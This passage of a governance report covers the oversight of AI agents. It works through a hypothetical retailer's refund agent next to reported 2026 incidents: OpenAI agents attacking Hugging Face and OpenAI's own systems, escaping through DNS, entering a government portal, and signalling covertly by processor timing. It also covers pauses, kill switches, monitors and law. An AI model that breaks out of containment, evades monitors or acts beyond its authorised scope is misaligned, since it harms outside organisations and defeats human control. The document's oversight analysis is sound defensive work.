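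OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models most important for assessing the company's safety claims.

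The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's reply gives a reason to start small, but employees do not need permission to speak to colleagues. Access to staff matters because the people who know of a problem may not be the ones OpenAI would choose for interviews. An assessor limited to approved interviews might never have met the responders who traced the alert in June 2026.

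Full access would have drawbacks. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and an assessor who read every staff message would see much that has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could address much of the complaint without granting full access, for example by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence and limiting what the assessor may publish.

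More broadly, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which Zvi considers an evaluator's main job. The assessors may find that a monitor misses a type of behaviour without finding out whether staff paused a training run when the rules required it. The Accord's third layer concerns whether a company's controls work, so OpenAI's first phase covers only part of it.

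The retailer can avoid some of these problems when it hires an outside auditor for its agent. The board committee should appoint the auditor and agree the scope, and managers should not be able to choose whom the auditor interviews. The committee should receive the full report, with a list of anything managers refused to provide.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

The dispute over access sharpened because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. The three then published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee.

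The Financial Express reports that they asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They denied mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures, and wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could share with outside experts. According to the letter, Korbak believed that company policy allowed his contacts with the investigators, and Balesni had worked on monitorability with the support of board members and executives.

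OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors. Wang said that one allegation against her was that she had accessed an executive's inbox. She said that OpenAI had originally given her that access for recruiting, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

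Outsiders cannot establish the real reason for the dismissals, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The board can, and it has a particular reason to, because whatever it finds, staff will tell it less if they come to believe that talking to directors or assessors could get them fired. It could ask an investigator who does not report to the managers involved to review the decision, and then tell staff plainly what they may discuss and with whom. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only with genuine employee-level access, and accused OpenAI of quietly withdrawing Altman's promise.

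### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. It has also opened some of its internal work to outsiders. On November 5, METR published an assessment, which NPR links to, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The findings added to concern that leading companies were close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. This subject is more sensitive than the quality of one set of tests, and the assessment was public before OpenAI announced its four agreements.

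Both companies had accepted limits on disclosure in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and shared non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to cover a whole company and repeat periodically, so it does not depend on a product launch.

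OpenAI's committee gets Transluce's unredacted report as a condition of the agreement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can get an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it has to request one. Automatic delivery is safer because those who most need a review may not realize it.

Both companies can be judged against GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommends continuous assessment that covers at least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalation. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and touches on monitoring. The two engagements with stated lengths last six weeks and four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access and information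 on how test results affect model release decisions.

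## Stopping, correcting and approving again

If the retailer finds and repairs a fault but returns the agent to service under the old tests and limits, its next evaluation will be no better informed than the last, and evaluating, directing and monitoring will not form a cycle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explicitly links monitoring to evaluation by listing monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

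OpenAI withdrew its long-running research model from staff, then restored limited access after making corrections. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured the model's failures. The company built new tests from those failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor can pause a session, but OpenAI lets the user decide whether to continue after a false alarm. A user who wants the task finished may be too quick to decide that the alarm was false.

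### The steps and who decides

| Step | Who decides at the retailer | The step is complete when |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | On-call staff, or software for a single case | Somebody has checked that the harm has stopped |
| Preserve records | On-call staff | Copies of the logs, settings and agent's notes are out of the agent's reach |
| Inform those affected | Responsible executive | Customers, suppliers and directors know enough to protect themselves or act |
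| Find the cause | Managers | Staff can reproduce the fault in a copy of the system |
| Correct | The agent's owner | The fault no longer appears in the copy |
| Re-test | People who did not make the repair | The results meet the restart conditions |
| Decide on restart | Management committee if the conditions are met, otherwise the board committee | Somebody has signed the decision and set the stages |
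| Revise tests, limits, detectors and tolerances | Managers for tests and detectors, the board or its committee for the rest | The agent has a renewed direction with a new expiry date |

Staff should contain the agent first, then copy the records before they repair anything, because a repair can erase the evidence. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storage that accepts each transcript once and allows no later edits.

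The executive should not wait for a full explanation before informing people. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found the intrusion on August 11, so it took 30 days to notify the Australian government. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations.

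Harm can also stop without anyone correcting its cause. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many of the agents disappeared during the July attack. The investigators' likely explanation is that OpenAI may have shut down their tests without realising what the agents were doing. A week later, agents in further tests were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

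Once staff understand a fault, they should search old records for it. After the September escape, OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitor had underrated the severity of some of these cases. When an agent had not obtained the information it was searching for, OpenAI had sometimes assumed that it had not got out.

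### Four ways to stop an agent

| Method | Speed | Cost at the retailer | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one permission, such as paying refunds without a clerk's approval | Minutes | About 25 hours of clerks' time a day to check 500 refunds | Honest customers wait, and the agent may try another way to settle the case |
| Revert to an earlier version | Hours to a day, if the supplier still offers it | Re-testing | Old faults return, and faults caused by tools or customers remain |
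| Hand one kind of work to people | Hours to days, depending on staff | About 19 clerks for all refund cases | Inexperienced clerks make their own mistakes |
| Suspend the agent | Minutes | About 63 clerks, or a queue that grows by 1,667 cases a day | Customers with unrelated questions wait too |

If staff know which function is causing the harm, they should usually stop only that function. If they don't, a wider stop is safer, and they can then restore functions one at a time. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI paused its advanced models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume.

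Staff also have to decide what happens to cases in progress. UK AISI's *Control Channel*, a guide to controlling the institute's evaluation software, lists separate commands for this. "Cancel" ends a task. "Drain" and "pause" both prevent new work from starting, but "drain" lets current work finish, while "pause" can hold it until somebody resumes it. For a suspected disclosure, the retailer should hold everything at once, including e-mails waiting to go out. For a rise in wrong refunds, it could let the agent finish answering customers and hold only the payments.

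### Restart conditions and rehearsals

The board should write the restart conditions before anyone needs to stop the agent. During a stop, the backlog grows every day, and managers may start to accept whatever evidence they have as enough to restart the agent. The board set the agent's permission to pay refunds of up to $200, so only the board can restore it after on-call staff remove it. But if the board agrees the conditions in advance, it can let the management committee restore the permission once they are met, without a special board meeting.

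AI developers' policies often cover only the decision to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are in place. This implies work may resume once the safeguards exist, but someone still has to decide what counts as suitable.

For wrong refunds, the retailer's board might set these conditions:

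- Staff have reproduced the fault, and the repair removes it.
- The agent has proposed 600 refunds in a copy of the order system, and no more than 16 are wrong.
- Somebody other than the agent's owner has checked the results.
- The agent then pays a tenth of refunds for a week, and clerks check them all.

The agent normally gets one refund in 60 wrong, so 600 refunds should include about ten errors. An agent with this error rate would pass the test about 97% of the time. An agent that issues wrong refunds in 2% of all cases would make about 38 errors and almost never pass. But an agent with twice the normal error rate would still pass about one time in five, so the trial week is also necessary. The trial week covers about 350 refunds, which clerks can check in under 18 hours.

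Managers can rehearse a stop by sending a test alert through the real system and timing how long staff take to read it, decide and stop the payments. Holding refunds for an hour affects about 21 customers and takes one clerk about an hour to cover. A full suspension for an hour sends about 69 cases to clerks and would keep around 14 of them busy.

The retailer should hold at least one rehearsal at night and another with the usual stop control out of order. Each rehearsal should include the restart, because that is when staff might discover that the payment service sends every queued refund twice.

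### The retailer from alarm to renewed approval

One Monday, reviewers find six wrong refunds in the week's sample of 300 cases, which suggests that behaviour A has risen from 0.5% to 2%. They see from the records that the rise began two weeks earlier. At $3,000 a day, the extra loss is already $42,000 and will exceed the board's tolerance of $50,000 in less than three days. If the board committee took a week to convene, the loss would reach $63,000.

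The estimate is also rough, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At 4.3%, the retailer would already have lost more than $100,000, so management has to act first and report to the board afterwards. In doing so it follows the board's existing direction, which requires clerks to approve every refund once extra losses reach $25,000.

By 9:30 that morning, on-call staff have removed the agent's permission to pay without approval and have copied the logs. The responsible executive tells the chair of the board committee the same day. Even if clerks catch only half of the wrong refunds, the extra loss falls to $1,000 a day, so the $8,000 would last eight days.

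On Tuesday, staff sort the wrong refunds by reason and find that most of the new ones are for parcels reported missing. The courier has changed its tracking service, which now often fails to respond. The agent treats a missing response as proof that the parcel is lost. The model has not changed, so reverting to an earlier version would not have helped. The retailer's tests missed the fault because the simulated tracking service always responded.

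On Wednesday, engineers change the payment service to reject refunds for missing parcels unless the courier has confirmed that the parcel is lost or a clerk has approved the payment. The extra loss stops at about $44,000.

In the first re-test, on Friday, the agent makes 19 wrong refunds among 600. Its owner wants to restart it anyway, since 19 is close to the limit of 16 and the clerks are tired. The management committee refuses because the condition for restarting is clear. Reviewers then discover that eight of the 19 involved parcels that the courier had marked "delayed" and the agent had treated as lost. After a second repair, the agent makes 11 errors in a new set of 600 and begins its trial week.

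Before the agent returns to full service, the board committee reviews the incident and renews the direction with these changes:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Outside services always answer | Each service also fails, or answers late |
| Limits | $200 per order | The same, plus confirmation from the courier for missing parcels |
| Detectors | 300 cases of any kind a week | 300 refunds a week, some other cases, and a daily count of refunds by reason |
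| Tolerance for behaviour A | $50,000 | $30,000 |

The daily count is the cheapest improvement. If the agent normally pays about 40 refunds a day for missing parcels, the 25 extra would have stood out on the first day. The lower tolerance allows ten days of losses at $3,000 a day. This would have been unrealistic with the old sample, which took two weeks on average to detect such a rise, but the new sample takes about a week. Raising the tolerance because the retailer nearly exceeded it would have been a mistake, since neither the fault nor the slow detection gives the board a reason to accept larger losses.

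### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped work during 2026, on a much larger scale.

| What stopped | Dates | Condition for restart | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | Training resumed in part |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs | OpenAI lifted the hold |
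| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | Attack tests, repairs and better controls | Training resumed without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI still described it as held back on November 18 |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported August 31 | | Evaluations resumed with software that blocks escape attempts |

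The August restart was gradual. Training and evaluation of Astra could resume only in research systems that met the new security rules, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to them first. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the hold on the largest run ended on August 28.

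Mediafax reports that, before the September pause, a person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes of the model reaching an outside chatbot, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then revised its procedures and decided not to return that model to training.

Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all the services that had kept limited outside connections for purposes such as logging. They also found a way to communicate by timing how long a processor took to load data. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from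 its monitors.

OpenAI's frontier models now train with an offline collection of web material. OpenAI will restore wider internet access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company has not described those safeguards. Unless OpenAI publishes its conditions, outsiders will have no standard for judging a decision to restore access.

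The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra applied to a product. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may replace GPT-6.1 Astra without ever releasing it.

### Control Room

OpenAI introduced Control Room, its stop system for research work, on November 9. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

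1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or a test, and the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or an automated monitor has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request.

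OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because its research programs are numerous and change often, so a stop control in each one would be unreliable. The software stores permissions briefly to handle the number of requests, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. At launch this applied to research on the most advanced models, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

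The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In September, more than two hours passed between the start of human review and the stop, and Control Room will help with a similar case only if the decision comes sooner. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running after it loses access to the model. Presumably, a script that an agent has already launched could finish. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

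The retailer could use the same design by having its payment service check, before every refund, that the agent still has permission to pay. If the check failed, the refund would wait for a clerk.

### Safety reviews between stages

Control Room also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, called for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, with the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. Control Room made an approved case compulsory only six weeks later, so these documents are probably less rigorous than the name suggests.

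OpenAI's guidelines propose firm stopping points. Developers would set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block further progress if the model exceeds them. An urgent alert would call a responder and pause the training run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI relies on its stage reviews after that stage.

Each review considers whether the combined protections suit the model's abilities and access. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. Once staff use the model, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, along with system controls and live monitoring. Evidence that a closed environment contained a model is therefore a poor argument for moving the model out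 of it.

The retailer faces a similar change when its agent stops drafting refunds and starts paying them. The clerk who approved each refund was a safeguard, and the review should establish what will replace that clerk.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject the internal advisory group's recommendations on safeguards, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee. The leaders who weigh the safety evidence are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial results.

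### Will developers stop when it matters?

The 2026 pauses are evidence that AI developers will stop. They delayed research, and the September pause covered far more than the run that had escaped. OpenAI also used the time well, since its attack tests found serious weaknesses that it then repaired. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence in one respect, because it kept a product off the market before any known harm to customers. But OpenAI did not halt the whole series. Its *Safety* news page lists a safety document for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26.

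The training pauses all came after a failure. OpenAI could have paused earlier, when its staff discovered the agents' message board in June, and Fortune reports that critics have asked why it did not. A company that pauses training only after outsiders are harmed gives them limited protection.

Commercial pressure makes the evidence harder to interpret. A pause delays products that bring in revenue, so a company that accepts one gives something up. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* links the company's openness about incidents to that sale, which has since been delayed. A short pause might reassure investors at little cost. Sam Altman has criticised companies that promise to slow down only if others do, but none of OpenAI's completed pauses lasted long enough to show what it would do if a rival were about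 to overtake it.

Outsiders also had little chance to check the pauses. OpenAI chose their scope, set the restart conditions and decided when it had met them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had restarted on October 1. METR and Redwood Research had not verified its monitoring repairs by then. Gina Neff, who heads a technology policy centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak.

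OpenAI made specific repairs and trained its models without internet access afterwards, so her criticism is too strong if it means that nothing changed. Her criticism of the lack of proof is fair. The record gives reason to expect that OpenAI will stop for days or weeks after a serious failure that it has noticed, but much less reason to expect a pause of many months, or one that begins before anything has gone wrong. An outside assessor with access to the stop records could at least confirm what OpenAI had paused and check the restart conditions before training resumed.

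## What law and official guidance require

For most companies, much of the evaluate-direct-monitor cycle is voluntary, as the 2026 pauses were for OpenAI and Anthropic. A retailer that uses an agent for customer service, for example, has few AI-specific duties. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and monitoring apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, and they start in December 2027 at the earliest. But older law already applies. Data-protection rules cover every disclosure of customer data (behaviour B), and directors of Delaware companies owe a duty of oversight whatever technology the company uses.

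| Rule | Status | Who must follow it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Law | Their developers | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| EU data-protection regulation (GDPR) | Law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | May 2018 |
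| Duty of oversight | Delaware case law | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | 1996 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Large AI developers | Annual audits from 2028 |
| CPS 230 | Binding standard of Australia's financial supervisor | Banks, insurers and pension funds | July 2025 |
| AI risk guidelines of Singapore's financial supervisor | Guidance | Financial institutions | Proposed November 2025 |
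| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Organisations that deploy agents | January 2026 |

A company can depart from guidance without breaking the law, though a supervisor may ask why it did. The ISO standards are also voluntary unless a contract makes them binding.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A retailer that builds its own agent on a bought model may therefore be both provider and deployer.

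Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. Refunds are not on the list, but the retailer's agent would probably be high-risk if it also decided which customers could buy on credit.

The Act therefore classifies agents by purpose, whereas the retailer ranks them by what they can do. The strictest rules cover an agent that only ranks job applications but may not cover one that pays out $60,000 a day. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2023 study, completed before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses. It also describes an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave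 away a games console. The agent had the same purpose in both places, so classifying it by purpose would not have distinguished the two deployments.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Omnibus also softened a duty that does apply to the retailer. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

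### Oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", the last of which is the Act's closest reference to emergent behaviour.

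*Regulating AI Agents* objects that these requirements assume people can follow an agent in real time and halt or reverse what it does. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The objection is strong for behaviour B, since nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it. It is weaker for wrong refunds, because staff can hold the next payment without knowing why the last one was wrong.

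The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties of deployers, who must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and authorities about risks and incidents. They must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, deployers do not have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This is debatable, because the Act requires providers to describe those measures in their instructions and deployers to follow the instructions. If the instructions require a person to approve every refusal of credit, the deployer probably has to arrange it, but it has much more freedom if they require only "appropriate oversight". A board should therefore read the instructions before managers buy the system.

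The six-month minimum for logs may be too short. Reviewers who rely on a weekly sample could take more than a year to find a rare disclosure. By then a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted those of the early cases. Data-protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data, so the board needs to record why it chose a longer period.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a financial institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law, so banks avoid some duplication.

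Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring a system after they sell it, by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. This requirement probably has no practical effect before December 2027, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk have not started. On a literal reading, however, it has applied since August 2, 2026, because Article 72 is outside the chapter that *Article 113* delays.

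Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The definition, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses. The deadline does not limit how long a provider takes to detect an incident, so a provider that took six months to notice one could still report it on time.

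### Continuing duties for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them against theft and attack, assess and reduce systemic risks from development through to use, and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice gives the details. *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent company that refused to sign. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model by the time it is released. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code lists loss of control as a risk to assess, but has no specific requirements for stopping an agent.

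The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. Most of the recorded incidents of 2026 happened at that stage, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess risks that arise during development, and it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that is never released.

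### Reporting before release

*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act because it "largely relies on reporting that takes place prior to market placement". A company's report may be accurate when filed but miss the most important effects of an agent in use. Later updates can be periodic reports, which still do not show a regulator what an agent is doing now.

The criticism is fair about what regulators see, because monitoring results mostly stay inside the company unless something serious happens. It would be too harsh as an account of what companies must do, since Articles 26 and 72 both require them to monitor AI systems in use.

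More reporting would help only if enough people were able to review it. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, including economists, lawyers and policy analysts as well as engineers. METR has about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of advanced agents. A board should not expect a regulator to notice a fault before the company's own staff do.

### Data protection and behaviour B

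For an EU retailer, the GDPR matters more than the AI Act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the GDPR as an outcome-based law, under which the organisation that decides how to use personal data must achieve certain results and be able to show that it has. The paper sees no basis for a company to deny liability for what its AI did autonomously. The Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no person had decided to discriminate after an automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants, many from minorities, as suspected of fraud. The Dutch data-protection regulator rejected this defence.

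In practice the duty is less absolute than it looks, because regulators often treat a company more leniently if it followed their guidance. Reed and colleagues put the resulting standard somewhere between reasonable care and strict liability. They also conclude that reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that companies must use technical controls to limit what data it can process. The retailer's access rule is one such control.

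A company must report a personal-data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer's direction does not include this step, so an EU retailer should add it.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. The duty began with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop this. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to the directors.

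Later decisions set out two ways directors can breach the duty, either by completely failing to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring information from an existing one.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of the first kind of failure. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of it. The company pointed out that it was subject to food-safety rules and that managers reported on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board itself had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety, a risk central to an ice-cream maker's business.

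The duty does not require a particular system, or one that works every time. To hold directors liable, shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Courts are also reluctant to treat commercial risk like lawbreaking. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, even though the board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. On this reasoning, the retailer's directors would rarely be liable for wrong refunds, but they would be at greater risk of liability if they ignored repeated reports of illegal disclosures.

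No Delaware court is known to have applied the duty to an AI agent. The closest parallel to Blue Bell would be an AI laboratory whose agents break into other companies' systems while warnings stay with junior staff. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026, but its board already had a safety committee, so plaintiffs would struggle to show that the directors had made no effort. A claim that the directors ignored warnings would depend on which warnings reached the committee.

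### State laws on large developers

Some US states regulate the developer, which avoids the EU's problem of classifying systems. *Regulating AI Agents* cites California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples, and warns that this approach can miss capable agents from smaller companies. California's law also covers internal deployment, since it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models.

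Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The White House Accord has a similar provision, but only for companies that volunteer. Agents' behaviour can change faster than an annual audit can detect. Ten weeks passed between the first note on OpenAI's message board and the company's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, so an auditor might have arrived months too late to prevent the breach. The audit could still establish whether the company had repaired what failed. None of these laws applies to a retailer that only buys its model.

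### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on January 22, 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework specifically for agents at the time. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users take responsibility for their part. The advice includes limiting an agent's tools and permissions, requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and continuing to test and monitor after launch.

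This covers nearly the whole cycle, and it applies to the retailer's agent whatever its purpose. But the framework is voluntary and sets no error rates or deadlines. In practice, a board can use it as a checklist to find what the direction has left out. The Singapore Consensus, from a conference that Singapore organised, is further from law. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

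### Financial supervisors

Financial supervisors are more explicit about boards' duties. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) makes the board accountable for overseeing operational risk under its standard CPS 230. The board must approve tolerance levels for disruption to critical operations, and the company must monitor and test its controls. The company must also tell APRA within 72 hours about an operational incident likely to have a material effect. The standard applies to an AI agent that handles a bank's payments as it does to any other system.

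In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents. MAS would expect the board and senior management to oversee AI risk. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rank each use by importance, and monitor systems after deployment. They would have a 12-month transition period after MAS issues the final guidelines.

In the UK, named senior managers of financial firms are personally responsible for what they oversee. The Mills Review, a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, acknowledged that delegating decisions to agents may make it hard to identify who was responsible. Reed and colleagues report that it also recommended the regulator use its own AI agents to supervise firms and look for faults that affect many of them at once. This would address part of the criticism of the EU Act, but it remains a recommendation.

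### Do better records increase liability?

When a detector finds a disclosure, it also creates a dated record that the company knew. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation can discourage good governance because thorough monitoring removes the excuse of ignorance and creates a duty to act, so companies "will naturally prefer ignorance". One finding may also be evidence of breaches of several laws. For example, bias that a bank discovers through monitoring required by its financial supervisor could also be evidence that it breached the AI Act and the GDPR. This is legal reasoning, without data on how companies behave.

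Whether ignorance is a defence depends on whether the duty requires knowledge. Under the GDPR, a disclosure can be a breach even if the company did not notice it. In Delaware, ignorance may protect directors from the charge that they ignored a warning, but they can also breach their oversight duty by having no reporting system at all.

A rough calculation for behaviour B also favours monitoring. At one disclosure in 20,000 cases, an unmonitored agent makes about 30 disclosures a year. If a good detector led staff to suspend and repair the agent after the first, the retailer would have one breach to report. Without the detector, the retailer would know of more than one breach if customers discovered and reported more than about 3% of the 30. Regulators may also be more lenient when a company reports its own breach. The UK data-protection regulator says in its enforcement policy that it will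 take self-reporting into account.

The argument that companies have an incentive to stay ignorant is much stronger for harm that victims cannot see. If the agent refused refunds more often to customers who write in poor English, no single customer could detect the pattern, and a retailer that never looked for it might never face a claim. A board that wants to know therefore has to order the check itself. It should also assign people to deal with the results, because a log full of unread warnings is worse evidence than a short one that led to action.

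Reed and colleagues also worry that oversight will become a formality. A regulator can easily confirm that a company tested its agent and filed the documents without judging whether either made the agent safer. They cite a review by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which found that many online services had left important governance information out of their risk assessments and had not made clear who was responsible for them. Incomplete risk assessments are a slightly different problem from complete ones that do nothing to improve safety.

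The table gives priority to records that are difficult to produce as a formality. A signed policy is easy to produce, but a failed test followed by a delayed launch, or a lower tolerance followed by an earlier alert, shows that oversight changed what the agent did.

| Duty | Status | Evidence the cycle should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Law for providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Timed stop tests, and trials of whether overseers notice planted faults |
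| Oversight, monitoring and suspension (Article 26) | Law for deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Named and trained overseers, retained logs, and dated suspensions and notices |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Law for providers of high-risk systems, in practice probably from December 2027 | Error rates in real use, and the corrections that followed |
| Continuing assessment of systemic risk | Law for developers of the most advanced models | Evaluations repeated after each major change, and incident reports |
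| Protection of personal data (GDPR) | Law | Attempts to break the access rule, and the time from awareness of each breach to notification |
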